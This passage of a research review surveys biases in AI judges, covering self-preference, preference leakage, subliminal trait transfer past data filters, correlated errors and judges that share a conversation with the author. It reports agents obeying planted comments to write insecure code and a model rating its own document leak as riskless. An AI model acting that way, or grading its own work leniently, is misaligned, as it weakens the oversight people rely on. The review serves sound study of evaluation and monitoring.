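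Two of the judges, Qwen3.8-27B and Granite-4.2-30B, each belonged to the same family as one of the coaches. Google's Gemma-4-31B was the neutral judge. If the Qwen judge favoured its family, it would place the Qwen coach higher relative to the Granite coach than Gemma did. None of the 14 comparisons showed a statistically clear bias towards family. In the only clear difference, the Qwen judge placed the Qwen coach 0.05 lower on correctness than Gemma did, on a scale from 0 to 1.

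Testing for bias towards the data source was harder, because both coaches had learned from data written by Claude. The team reasoned that if this data led a Claude judge to score replies more highly, more of it should make the effect larger. They compared scores from Claude Sonnet 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol as the training set grew from 1,000 to 3,800 examples. On correctness, Claude's scores rose by 0.109 relative to GPT's for the Qwen coach but fell by 0.053 for the Granite coach. No criterion showed the predicted rise for both coaches.

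This is weaker evidence against preference leakage than it may seem. If the coaches had already picked up Claude's habits from the first 1,000 examples, the bias would be constant across training sizes and the test would miss it. After 1,000 examples, Claude already gave higher correctness scores than GPT did, by 0.059 for the Qwen coach and 0.200 for the Granite coach. The difference could equally be due to favouritism or leniency, and the design can't distinguish them. DeShong and colleagues acknowledge that a constant bias can't be detected with a single data source.

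The control judge, GPT-6.1 Sol, may also have favoured replies that resembled Claude's, because every judge saw Claude's original reply as a reference answer when scoring correctness and completeness. The teacher and the Claude judge were different versions, so they were less closely related than in the same-model case with the 23.6% score. No dental expert has graded the replies, and agreement among the five judges doesn't show whether any of them was right.

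The two studies also measured different things. Li and colleagues forced a choice between two answers, whereas DeShong and colleagues scored each reply by itself. A small bias in scores can decide many close comparisons. If two equally good students' scores differ from question to question with a standard deviation of 0.2, a bias of 0.05 towards one of them would raise its win rate from 50% to about 60%. Several of the dental study's confidence intervals included a bias of that size. Both results could therefore be correct if the favouritism was too small to detect in absolute scores but large enough to change a ranking.

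### Self-preference and how much of it is earned

Self-preference is the simpler case in which a judge rates its own outputs above equally good ones from other sources. In an influential early study, *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) had GPT-4, GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 summarise news articles and then judge the summaries. The models favoured their own summaries over those by other models and people, and GPT-4 could identify its own 73.5% of the time. Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 to recognise their own summaries better also increased their preference for those summaries.

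The researchers suggested that models favour their own work because they recognise it, but cautioned that a correlation couldn't establish this. News summaries also have no correct answer, so a judge that prefers its own summary may have written a better one. Judges in the preference leakage study mostly failed to identify their students, so that bias doesn't seem to depend on recognition.

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested self-preference on mathematics, factual questions and programming, where they could check the answers. Much of the self-preference was justified because the preferred answers were correct. On mathematics problems that only one of two models had solved, Qwen2.5-72B was right in 97% of the cases where it chose its own answer. But when its own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86%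 of the time. Both figures can be true because when only one of two models is right, a strong model is rarely the one that is wrong.

Some of that 86% may have nothing to do with authorship, because a judge that couldn't solve a problem may also be unable to mark answers to it. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested this on four earlier experiments, including those by Panickssery and colleagues and by Chen and colleagues. They replaced the judge's inferior answer with another model's inferior answer to the same question and asked the judge to choose again. If the judge chose the other model's answer just as often, authorship couldn't be the reason it had preferred its own.

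This comparison accounted for 89.6% of the measured self-preference, and about half of the individual results lost statistical significance. The effect disappeared in the repeat of the news-summary experiment, where GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 were more likely to favor other models' inferior summaries than their own. That test used GPT-5 to judge which summaries were inferior, so it is less conclusive than one with checkable answers.

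Some models still showed real self-preference after the correction. On MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, Qwen2.5-72B gave its own wrong answers an average 62% probability of being better than the alternative. After the correction, 19 percentage points of self-preference remained, though this is based on only 50 questions. In tests by Chen and colleagues, reasoning before the verdict had reduced harmful self-preference. Once Roytburg and colleagues applied their correction, the benefit was inconsistent, and some Qwen models favoured themselves more when they reasoned first.

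Given these results, a barrier that replaces a judge because it wrote one of the answers would remove only the smaller problem, the judge's bias toward its own answer. The larger problem is that the judge can't do the task, and an equally weak replacement wouldn't fix that. On questions with checkable answers, comparing the answers with a key avoids both problems.

What a judge is told about its identity can also matter. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) reports tests of how models associate words with their own names and those of rivals. Llama, Qwen and Mistral models favoured themselves, but switched to favouring a rival when their instructions falsely identified them as that rival. The tests did not involve grading, but they suggest that some of a model's apparent preference for its own weights is a response to a name in its instructions.

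### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In all the experiments described so far, a person could read the training data and perhaps notice the teacher's habits. Subliminal learning is the transfer of a trait from teacher to student through data that seem unrelated to it. Cloud and colleagues introduced the effect and published it in *Nature* in 2026. *Reproducing and Evaluating the Generalizability of Subliminal Learning in Open-Weight Models* (van der Weijden, Brack and Báez Santamaría, 2026) repeated the central experiment on models that anyone can download.

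Researchers instructed a model to love a particular animal, then asked it to continue sequences of numbers. A filter discarded every reply that was not a correctly formatted list of numbers. The researchers fine-tuned a student, a fresh copy of the same model, on 10,000 of the remaining lists and asked it to name its favourite animal. They trained a control student on numbers written by a copy that had not been told to love an animal.

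The replication confirmed the effect in Qwen2.5-7B and found it stronger for politicians than for animals. The control student named Donald Trump in about 0.06% of its replies, while a student trained only on numbers from a teacher instructed to love Trump named him in about 78%. But students of teachers that loved elephants, dogs or tigers named those animals less often than the control did. Sequences of chess moves transmitted the traits more weakly than numbers, and Mistral's Ministral-8B showed almost no effect.

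Teacher and student normally have to start from the same weights, and *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) offers an explanation. An instruction about owls slightly shifts the teacher's choice of numbers, in a way that has no meaning outside that network. A student with the same starting weights has the same internal links between owls and numbers, so training it to reproduce the shifted numbers can also move it towards owls. In a differently built network, the same shift would be linked to something else or to nothing.

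Researchers still disagree about how general the effect is. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that one group considers it an artefact of low-rank fine-tuning, which trains a small set of added weights instead of the original ones. Another group also found the effect only with this method but regards the method as part of the mechanism. The replication used low-rank fine-tuning too, so it doesn't show whether the effect occurs without it. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* also cites evidence that ordinary prose can carry a trait between differently built models. Shared starting weights may therefore be essential only when the data are as bare as lists of numbers.

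*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) describes the effect as apparently brittle. Across 30 traits, it found that the individual traits that transferred varied a good deal, but related traits consistently moved together. An auditor who tests a student only for the teacher's exact trait might therefore miss a related one.

A judge can pass on a trait without writing anything for the student to read. In *Subliminal Reinforcement Learning*, Kim and Choi (2026) had a student write invented words or numbers and gave it only a judge's scores. The judge was a copy of the student's base model with a preference for one animal. The student made eight attempts at each prompt, and training increased the likelihood of the higher-scoring ones. After 80 rounds, Kim and Choi compared the student with an otherwise identical student whose judge preferred a different animal.

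In 17 of the 46 valid versions of this experiment, the student moved clearly towards its judge's animal. Removing only the difference between the two judges' scores removed the effect. The shifts were small, typically changing the relative likelihood of the two animals' names by about 7%. In several clear cases, the animal the student actually named hardly changed. Kim and Choi detected no transfer when the judge came from the other model family. They did find that judges that favoured undesirable answers, such as rude ones, could lead the student to give such answers itself.

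### Filtering as a barrier

Subliminal learning limits what a data filter can do. According to *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, the format filter in the original experiments discarded 23% to 38% of the number data, and the trait still transferred. van der Weijden and colleagues trained a simple classifier to tell numbers written by a panda-loving teacher from ordinary ones. It scored 0.53, where 0.50 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Limiting the teacher to one-digit numbers instead of three-digit ones made the transfer stronger, though it might be expected to leave less room for a hidden signal.

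Filters are still useful against other leaks. They can remove copied test questions, a marking scheme or the teacher's name, and rewriting can remove some of the style that a related judge rewards. Preference leakage in the study by Li and colleagues probably depended on visible habits of style, because the Mistral and Qwen students did not share starting weights with GPT-4o or Gemini. The score was no higher when a Mistral teacher taught a Mistral student than when GPT-4o taught directly. This gives no sign that a hidden channel added to the visible one, although the experiment was not designed to look for it.

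These experiments did not test whether subliminal learning inflates a judge's scores. It plausibly could, since a preference for confident or flattering answers is a trait much like a preference for owls. The risk would be greatest when the teacher, student and judge all derive from the same base model. A developer could then remove every suspicious sentence from the training data and still pass the judge's preferences to the student.

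An alternative to inspecting the student's data is to inspect its weights. *Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026) starts from the idea that a teacher's hidden trait changes the student in much the same way whatever the subject of the data, while the changes from learning real skills vary with the subject. Comparing the changes caused by datasets on different subjects could therefore expose the trait. The method assumes that the trait isn't needed for the tasks. It also requires access to the weights, which a customer or outside evaluator often lacks.

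Choosing a teacher with different starting weights is simpler, but it conflicts with some advice on how to teach well. In *Polyglot Teachers*, Miranda, Vulić and Korhonen (2026) compared AI systems that write training data in several languages. They recommend matching the teacher's model family to the student's when the teacher's quality is unknown. The matched teacher was among the best two for three of the four base models they tried. In two of those cases, the teacher was a chat version of the base model it taught, which is close to the arrangement in which subliminal learning is strongest.

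## How independent a judge from another developer is

The usual remedy for a related judge is a judge from another developer. This should remove most favouritism between related models, since Li and colleagues found little bias even between distant members of one model family. But two unrelated models can still make the same mistakes, perhaps because their developers used similar data and methods. The new judge would not detect a score inflated by those shared mistakes.

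### The same wrong answers

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured how often two models picked the same wrong option on multiple-choice questions they both got wrong. This leaves out agreement on right answers, which any two good models will share. On HELM, a leaderboard run by Stanford, 71 models had answered 14,042 questions with three wrong options each. Random errors would match a third of the time, but the models' errors matched 60% of the time. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, where most questions had ten options, random errors would match 13% of the time, and the models' errors matched 42% of the time.

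Random guessing is a weak baseline because a well-written wrong option can fool two unrelated models. Comparing pairs of models from the same company with pairs from different companies is more informative. After adjusting for accuracy, a shared company added only 2 percentage points to the match rate on HELM and 7 on the Hugging Face leaderboard, where a shared architecture added 8. Accuracy mattered more on HELM, where two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average matched almost 14 points more often.

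Different company names also don't guarantee that two models are independent. Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.9% of the HELM questions they both got wrong, and the researchers knew of no public link between them.

Kim and colleagues then used one model's answers as the key for marking the others. Each judge overstated the accuracy of models weaker than itself, because it marked shared mistakes as correct. It understated the accuracy of stronger models, because it marked their correct answers wrong when its own answers were mistaken. This method is cruder than normal AI judging, in which the judge reads the answer and may be persuaded by it.

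### Similarity and judge scores

*Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) introduces a similarity measure called Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement (CAPA). It uses the probabilities that each model gives to the options of a multiple-choice question. The observed agreement, c_obs, is the chance that two models would pick the same option if each picked at random according to its probabilities, averaged over all questions.

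Two accurate models will often agree simply because both are right. If the models give the correct option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and every question has m options, independent models would agree at a rate of

c_exp = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂)/(m − 1).

CAPA is the agreement beyond this, as a share of the most there could be:

(c_obs − c_exp)/(1 − c_exp).

Two independent models that are each 70% accurate on four-option questions would be expected to agree 52% of the time, so c_exp is 0.52. If two models with that accuracy actually agree 76% of the time, their CAPA is 0.5. A CAPA of zero means that two models are no more alike than independent models of the same accuracy.

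Nine AI judges, working without an answer key, marked 39 models' written answers to MMLU-Pro questions. Every judge tended to give higher scores to models more similar to itself, and the correlation between similarity and score averaged 0.84. Much of the difference in scores may be deserved, because better models also tend to resemble a good judge. Controlling for the models' multiple-choice accuracy reduced the correlation to between 0.35 and 0.65, but it remained statistically significant for every judge. For instance, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the smaller Qwen2.5-7B's answers correct and 67% of Llama-3.1-70B's, although the Llama model was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version.

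The remaining correlation doesn't prove that similarity causes the higher scores. Multiple-choice accuracy is an imperfect measure of how good the written answers were, and similarity may partly reflect differences in quality that accuracy misses. Goel and colleagues acknowledge that a causal test would need a way to make a model less similar without making it worse.

When 130 models were compared with models of about the same accuracy from other developers, the more accurate models made more similar mistakes. The difficulty of the questions explained little of this trend. If the trend continues, choosing a judge from another developer will add the least independence among the strongest models, which people most want as judges.

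Similarity also affected teaching. When a small model labelled the training data for a larger one, the larger model improved more on tasks where the two had started out less alike. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the gap in accuracy. This is in tension with the advice from Miranda and colleagues to match the teacher's family to the student's, though their teachers wrote whole answers and the small models here only supplied labels.

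### Where another family helps

The best evidence for using a different judge comes from tasks with checkable answers. In *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025) had models accept or reject one another's solutions on nine benchmarks. They measured the checker's gain, which is the accuracy of the accepted solutions minus that of all solutions. If a model solves 60% of problems and 75% of the solutions the checker accepts are correct, the gain is 15 points.

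Checkers gained most when checking solutions from other model families and least when checking their own. The gains were largest in mathematics and logic. Models that were better at solving the problems were more likely to accept their own wrong answers, but slightly less likely to accept wrong answers from other families.

Favouritism may not explain all of the difference. Qwen3 models already checked their work in 96% of their solutions, so a second look by the same model had little to add. Lu and colleagues also defined "family" more narrowly than "developer", counting Alibaba's Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 as separate families, and a base model and its chat version as separate too. Their results show that a less similar checker helps, but not that it has to come from another company.

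### Reward models with the same starting weights

Changing the developer changes the weights, training data and training method together. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, came much closer to isolating the effect of the weights. They pre-trained Google's T5 model five times at each of three sizes, changing only the random seed, which sets the initial weights and the sample of text the model sees. They then fine-tuned each copy five times on the same human preferences, again changing only the seed. The resulting 25 reward models per task and size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data.

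One reward model picked the best of 64 summaries. At the largest size, the average pick was 2.21 points above a typical summary by that model's own scores. The gain was 1.96 points when scored by reward models from the same pre-training run and 1.68 when scored by those from other runs. The model's own scores were therefore inflated by 0.53 points relative to models from other runs, but by only 0.25 relative to models from the same run.

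This is direct evidence that sharing weights hides errors. The two kinds of checker had the same architecture, preference data and kind of pre-training text, but differed in whether they started fine-tuning from the same weights as the reward model they were checking. Even the 1.68 may be too high, since all the reward models learned from the same human preferences and could share mistakes from them.

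Using an ensemble, which averages the scores of several reward models, corrected some of the errors. A larger reward model scored summaries picked by a single reward model above ordinary ones 85.3% of the time. The rate was 87.3% for an ensemble of five reward models from the same pre-training run and 90.0% for five from different runs.

Neither kind of ensemble fixed the errors that all its members made. When the researchers trained a chatbot against the more diverse ensemble, the share of its answers formatted as lists rose to about half, though only 8% of the answers in the preference data were formatted that way. Summaries doubled in length. *Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves that as an ensemble grows, independent errors average out and the ensemble converges on whatever bias its members share.

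Models from different developers can have different biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) compared reward models built on Google's Gemma with others built on Meta's Llama. When a prompt asked for the greatest thing ever in one word, a Gemma-based reward model gave its top scores to variants of "Love". A Llama-based one, trained by the same developer on the same preference data, favored "Freedom". The researchers found the same leanings in the underlying pre-trained models, and the leanings persisted when they trained their own reward models on identical data.

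A customer who wants a judge with different leanings should therefore ask which base model it uses, since two companies that build on Llama may sell judges with the same leaning. However, the tests used single-word answers, so it is unclear how much these leanings affect essay grading.

### Panels of judges

If one outside judge isn't independent enough, several might be. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) summarizes the case for panels. In 2024, Verga and colleagues reported that panels of smaller models from different families outperformed a single large judge on six datasets. Panels also cancel out individual judges' quirks.

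How much they cancel depends on the correlation between the judges' errors. If k judges have errors with the same variance σ², and every pair of errors has correlation ρ, the variance of the average error is

σ²[ρ + (1 − ρ)/k].

Adding judges shrinks only the second term, so the variance can't fall below ρσ². A panel of k judges has the same variance as k/(1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent judges. With a correlation of 0.4, nine judges are equivalent to 2.1 independent ones, and adding more can't raise that number above 2.5.

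A panel does even less to reduce inflation that comes from the teacher's mistakes. In the shared-error model, a judge inflates the score in proportion to the correlation between its errors and the teacher's. When a panel averages its members' scores, it also averages their inflation. If each member's errors have a correlation of 0.3 with the teacher's, a panel of a hundred inflates the score by the same amount as one judge. The panel's score is steadier than a single judge's, which may make it look more trustworthy than it is.

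Kohli tested nine models from seven families on three sets of language-inference questions. One set asked whether one sentence followed from another. A hundred people labelled each question, and the majority label counted as correct. The nine judges were equivalent to between 2.2 and 2.5 independent ones. On the main set, the panel was right 72.0% of the time and its best judge 71.8%. Independent judges with the same error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. On the other two sets, the best judge beat the panel, though picking the best judge in advance requires human labels.

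Many of the questions were ambiguous, so judges could appear to share errors when the majority label was debatable. But even on questions where at least 80% of people agreed, the panel was equivalent to only 2.7 independent judges. Kohli estimates that ten people labelling the same questions were equivalent to between four and six independent labellers. Asking the models to reason step by step made their errors slightly more correlated.

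In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), adding votes from the same small model barely improved accuracy. Five votes from Qwen3-1.7B were right 48.2% of the time on one benchmark, compared with 46.3% for a single vote. Mixing judges from different model families didn't make their errors independent.

### Newer judges

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured the errors of more recent models. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 each picked the preferred answer in 91% to 93% of 400 pairs from the benchmark RewardBench. Their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, so the three judges together provide as much evidence as 1.4 independent judges. In a wider group that included three Gemini models, the correlation was 0.42 between models from different companies and 0.40 between Gemini models.

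Part of this correlation may come from mistakes in the benchmark's labels. If 5% of the labels were wrong, three judges with 92% measured accuracy and completely unrelated real errors would still show a correlation of about 0.56, because all three would usually be marked wrong on the mislabelled pairs. Mislabelling is a less likely explanation for PKU-SafeRLHF, a set of safety comparisons on which the same three judges had 71% accuracy and a correlation of 0.60, because it would have to be very common to produce that correlation. The judges may instead share a view of safety that differs from the one behind the labels.

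Correlated votes can also make the evidence that two models differ look stronger than it is. Hossain and colleagues applied two tests to the votes of ten judges. One counted every vote as separate evidence, and the other counted each question once. In up to 28% of comparisons, only the first test found a significant difference.

Adding weaker judges made the panel more independent but not consistently more accurate. The errors of leading models and small open-weight models had a correlation of only 0.07, and a mixed panel of 11 was equivalent to 3.8 independent judges, compared with 1.9 for the six leading models alone. The mixed panel was right 91.5% of the time on RewardBench, slightly less than the 93.3% for GPT, Claude and Grok, but it did better on the safety comparisons, at 71.3% against 68.0%.

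### Marking people's work

*Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) compared AI judges with human raters on material that included essays by English learners. The judges were GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.8 Flash, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash and Jev, a classifier that returns probabilities instead of text. On a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, the judges' agreement on the essays averaged 0.38 with one another and 0.18 with the human ratings. The human raters' agreement with each other was 0.50. The judges also agreed more with one another than with people on all six other sets that used graded scales.

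The judges' severity was a large part of the problem. People put 36% of the essay ratings in the top two levels, while none of these four judges put more than about 4% there. The researchers suggest that the human raters followed conventions missing from the rubric the judges received. If a judge were equally severe towards everyone, grades would fall but the ranking wouldn't change, and a school could correct the grades using a sample of human ones. The school couldn't detect the problem by adding a judge from another of these companies, because that judge would be severe too. Panels of judges didn't clearly beat the best single judge here either.

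Perplexity's Decider, a version of Qwen fine-tuned to choose among fixed answers, did much better on the essays than the other judges. It matched the human rating up to 51% of the time, depending on how the question was put, which is about as often as a human rater did. The three language models matched the rating 14% to 30% of the time, and Jev, the same kind of classifier as the Decider, did so no more than 15% of the time. Rao and Callison-Burch couldn't explain the Decider's result.

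Mathematics has clearer marking rules, but AI judges struggled with students' work there too. *RealMath-Eval* (Mao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) tested models from Google, OpenAI, Alibaba and DeepSeek on 224 exam answers by high-school students and 224 AI-written answers to the same problems. Given the marking scheme, the judges matched the expert's score exactly on 26–38% of the student answers and 37–68% of the AI-written ones. A second human marker matched the expert on 82% of a sample of student answers.

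All four judges marked students' answers less accurately than AI-written ones, so a school that tests a judge on AI-written answers will probably overestimate how accurately it marks students' work. The study doesn't report whether the four judges made mistakes on the same students' answers. If they didn't, combining their marks could still help.

Agreement with other AI judges is therefore a poor test of a judge. DeShong and colleagues used it to screen judges for their dental coach. They kept a local judge if, on most criteria, it agreed with two commercial judges about as well as those two agreed with each other. A judge that makes the same mistakes as the commercial judges can pass this screen.

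### How much a change of developer removes

Three of these studies allow a direct comparison between pairs of models from the same developer and pairs from different ones.

| Study and material | Measure | Same developer | Different developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kim and colleagues, HELM | Matching wrong answers | 62% | 60% |
| Kim and colleagues, Hugging Face | Matching wrong answers | 54% (same architecture too) | 40% |
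| Kohli, language inference | Error correlation | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Kohli, RewardBench | Error correlation | 0.54 | 0.43 |
| Hossain and colleagues, RewardBench | Error correlation | 0.40 | 0.42 |

The figures from Kim and colleagues are for models of average accuracy. Among models on the Hugging Face leaderboard, changing both company and architecture removed about a third of the agreement beyond chance. In the other comparisons, changing the developer removed a fifth or less. The exact differences are uncertain, because Kohli's panel had only two same-developer pairs and all the same-developer pairs in the study by Hossain and colleagues were Gemini models. But the studies give no evidence that using another company's judge removes most of the shared error.

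This is consistent with preference leakage nearly disappearing between distantly related models, because the preference leakage score does not measure any bias that both judges share. A judge from another developer can therefore make a comparison between two student models fairer while still overstating how much both have improved.

Using a judge from another developer seems to help most in mathematics and logic, where a checker from another model family catches errors that the solver's own family misses. The benefit is small for general preferences and safety, at least among the leading models. Judges from several companies all graded students' essays harshly, which researchers discovered only by comparing the judges' scores with human grades.

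## Experiments on judges that share a conversation with the author

Having the same model judge in a new chat that contains only the finished work is a simpler barrier than using a judge from another developer. Several experiments have kept the judge the same and varied the information it received.

### An essay editor that scores its own edits

The essay-editing experiment by Pan and colleagues started with 23 college application essays written by people. In each round, GPT-3.5 as judge scored the current essay from 1 to 10 and suggested improvements, and GPT-3.5 as author rewrote it. Both roles used the same rubric, which covered grammar, depth, detail and style. Each role saw either one or three earlier rounds, which gave four combinations and 92 editing sequences of five rounds each. The researchers then repeated the procedure with GPT-4.

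Twenty-three hired raters with a background in the humanities scored the essays by the same rubric. Three of them scored each essay, and nobody saw two essays from the same sequence. A second GPT-3.5 judge also scored each essay, without seeing the earlier rounds or influencing the edits.

The judge in the loop gave the original essays roughly the same scores as people did. As the editing went on, its scores rose well above the human scores, which levelled off and then fell in the last round. The fresh judge's scores stayed close to the human scores. Grammar was the only item on which scores from both people and the judge in the loop kept rising.

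The fresh judge had the same weights as the author. By the shared-error model, a fresh copy of GPT-3.5 should also overrate an essay edited to score well with GPT-3.5. The fresh judge hardly overrated the essays, so most of the inflation probably came from what the judge in the loop could see, including its own advice and earlier scores. A judge that can see its advice may raise the score because the author followed it, whether or not the essay has improved.

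In one published sequence, GPT-3.5's scores for an essay's detail only loosely matched the changes in the text. It raised the score from 5 to 8 after a round of light rewording, then to 9 after the author mainly added two sentences about leadership at the end. When the author next returned the essay apparently unchanged, GPT-3.5 lowered the score to 7.

The gap between the judge in the loop and the human graders depended on the author and the judge seeing the same history, and it was larger when both had seen three earlier rounds than when both had seen one. The amount of history alone can't explain this, because the settings with unequal histories contained more history than the setting with one round each, yet their gap was not statistically significant. Pan and colleagues suggest that a shared history leads both roles to misread the rubric in the same way. But each setting had only 23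 starting essays, so the settings with unequal histories could have had a modest gap that went undetected. Giving the judge no history is therefore a safer barrier than giving it a different amount from the author.

GPT-4 showed a weaker effect. Its scores still looked inflated, but the human scores also rose in the later rounds. The author and judge were always the same model, so the experiment can't show whether the history would have misled a different model.

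### Earlier scores in the judge's context

*Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems* (Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues, 2026) focuses on the scores in an editing history rather than the drafts or advice. Eight models graded 20 fixed texts on a scale from 0 to 5, where 4 was the pass mark. In one condition, the judge also read that the text was a revision, which attempt it was, and its previous score. The researchers picked that score at random from below the pass mark, so it contained no information about the text.

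Seven of the eight models gave lower scores when they saw this note. Claude 4.5 Sonnet's scores fell by an average of 0.71 points and its pass rate by 22 percentage points. GPT-4.1's scores fell by an average of 0.41 points and its pass rate by 14 percentage points. Llama-3.1-8B showed no clear change. The effect was weakest on code review. In a closer test on one piece of creative writing, the first digit of GPT-4.1's score was probably 5 without the note and almost certainly 4 with it, whether the earlier score was 1.0 or 3.9.

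The experiment did not separate the effect of the earlier score from that of the attempt number, which appeared in the same note. It also used only failing scores, so it can't show that a high earlier score raises the next one, as may have happened in the essay loop.

Telling the judge to ignore the note did not work reliably. On one summary, GPT-4.1's score fell by 0.43 points without a warning and by 0.46 with one. Asking it to reason step by step increased the drop to 0.63. The warning worked better when GPT-4.1 checked messages against marketing rules. A false earlier label lowered its accuracy by 7.8 percentage points without the warning and not at all with it. Removing the earlier score avoids the problem without relying on the judge to follow an instruction.

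Other people's work in a judge's conversation can have a similar effect. Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *Impacts of Histories and Models on LLM Grading* that Grok's grades for student reports shifted significantly when its earlier grading stayed in the conversation.

### Judging an action from the judge's own earlier turn

In *Self-Attribution Bias*, Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026) tested how ten models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI judge work that a conversation presents as their own. In the coding tests, a model wrote a patch (a proposed change to a program) and rated it from 0 to 10. In the computer-use tests, models rated the risk of actions such as clicking a link in a scam email or forwarding a confidential document.

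The researchers compared three ways of asking for the rating. In the fresh version, the patch appeared in a user's message in a new conversation. In the previous-turn version, the patch was the model's own last reply, and the user then asked for a rating. In the same-turn version, the model wrote the patch and rated it in a single reply.

For the patches, the researchers could check the ratings by running the software's tests. They summarised the results with AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). This is the chance that the judge rates a randomly chosen working patch above a randomly chosen faulty one, with a tie counting as half. A judge that guesses scores 0.5 and a perfect judge scores 1.

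AUROC was 0.99 in the fresh version, 0.92 in the previous-turn version and 0.89 in the same-turn version. This means that the judge rated a faulty patch above a working one in about 1 of 100 pairs in the fresh version, and in about 11 of 100 when it rated the patch in the reply that contained it. Most of the drop came from higher ratings for faulty patches. Ratings for working patches changed less, so subtracting a fixed amount from every rating would not fix the problem.

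The safety tests produced some larger shifts. In a coding test, the researchers planted comments in a program that told the model to write insecure code, and kept the patches in which it complied. In one setting of this test, the judge was five times as likely to approve such a patch when the conversation presented it as the judge's own. In an email simulation, Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the leak of a confidential document 9 or 10 out of 10 for risk in a fresh conversation, but 0 when it had just leaked the document itself. Large shifts towards caution also occurred, but five to ten times less often.

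The researchers varied how much Claude Sonnet 4 could reason before rating the risk of its code, and found no consistent change in the bias.

For the most part, the bias appeared only when the judge had produced the work itself and the conversation presented it as the judge's own. When the patches came from another model, AUROC stayed at 0.99 even if the conversation presented them as the judge's own. The computer-use tests were a partial exception, because ratings also shifted for actions the researchers had written in advance.

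This can mislead anyone who tests a judge before using it. A developer might collect patches from several sources, insert them into the planned conversation format and find that the judge rates them accurately. The same judge could do worse in use, when it rates patches it has just written, so a realistic test has to let the judge produce the work before rating it.

Khullar and colleagues don't know what causes the bias, and their conversations were much shorter than most real agent sessions. But a model with the same weights avoided the bias when it judged in a new conversation, so a new conversation is an effective barrier against this bias.

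### Why a labelling test can miss the effect

Khullar and colleagues also varied the prompt in the fresh version, naming the judge as the patch's author, naming another model, or naming no author. Each model's average risk ratings under these prompts typically differed by no more than half a point on the 10-point scale. Telling a model that it wrote something had much less effect than placing the work in its own earlier turn.

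Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview describes a test in which Claude models, acting as judges, scored the safety of an AI agent's behaviour in simulated tasks. In some tasks the agent had done something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions. The prompt attributed the behaviour either to Claude or to another company's model, and Anthropic measured how much more lenient the judge was when the behaviour was attributed to Claude.

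Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 favoured the Claude label by less than 0.2 points out of 10. For an earlier version of Mythos Preview, the difference was below 0.1 and not statistically significant. Claude Haiku 4.5, a smaller model, showed more favouritism, especially when its instructions included a reminder that it was Claude. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was in between and showed noticeable favouritism in three of the four versions of the test.

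All the behaviour in this test came from a small Claude model that was not among the judges. Anthropic chose this design so that a judge's ability to recognise its own work would not affect the result. This isolates the effect of the label, but the judge never saw its own work, and the work never appeared in the judge's own earlier turn. Those two conditions mattered most in Khullar and colleagues' results, so a judge could pass this test and still be far too lenient when it is used in an agent to approve what it has just done itself.

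That form of bias may not matter for Anthropic's audits if the judge reads each finished transcript in a new conversation. Shared preferences are a greater concern there. In another evaluation in the same document, a version of Claude Opus 4.6 scored about 1,000 conversations from each of several Claude models on how well they followed Anthropic's written principles. Anthropic acknowledges that a model that reasons like its grader may score better for that reason alone. It doubts this had much effect, citing an earlier test for self-preference. A test that changes only the label can't settle the question, because Li and colleagues found that a judge can favour a related model's answers without recognising them.

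Labels can also bias judges. In *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges*, judges scored sets of story elements that models had chosen from a common list. A set scored 0.43 points higher on a 7-point scale when it was labelled as the judge's own than when it was labelled as another model's. Relative to the length of the scale, this is at least three times the effect that Anthropic found for its Opus models. Without labels, self-preference disappeared after the researchers controlled for the quality of the selections and how harshly each judge scored. With research proposals, labelling the work as the judge's own raised overall scores by 0.2 points out of 10 but lowered scores for feasibility.

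The type of task may explain some of the difference. Reasonable judges can disagree about which story elements are original, so a label has more room to affect their judgment than when an agent has clearly broken a rule.

Model names can influence a judge even when nobody draws attention to them. In *Value Leakage*, Betley, Treutlein and colleagues (2026) gave coding agents a file of answers to grade. One model had written all the answers, but the file attributed them to different models. Agents running on Claude scored answers labelled Claude Opus 3 higher than those labelled GPT-4o. Agents running on OpenAI's models did the reverse on one of two datasets. The agents' reports mostly gave no sign that the labels had influenced the grades. Telling the agents to grade fairly removed the bias in the Claude agents but not in the OpenAI ones, so deleting the model names from the file would be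 a better precaution.

### A fresh context or a different model

*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) compared two separate barriers, a fresh context and a different model. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 programs, tutorials and presentation scripts and planted five errors in each. Claude then reviewed them in the original conversation or in a new one, and models from OpenAI and Google reviewed them in new conversations. The paper scored the reviews by F1, which combines the share of planted errors a reviewer found with the share of its reported errors that matched planted ones. A perfect review would score 100%.

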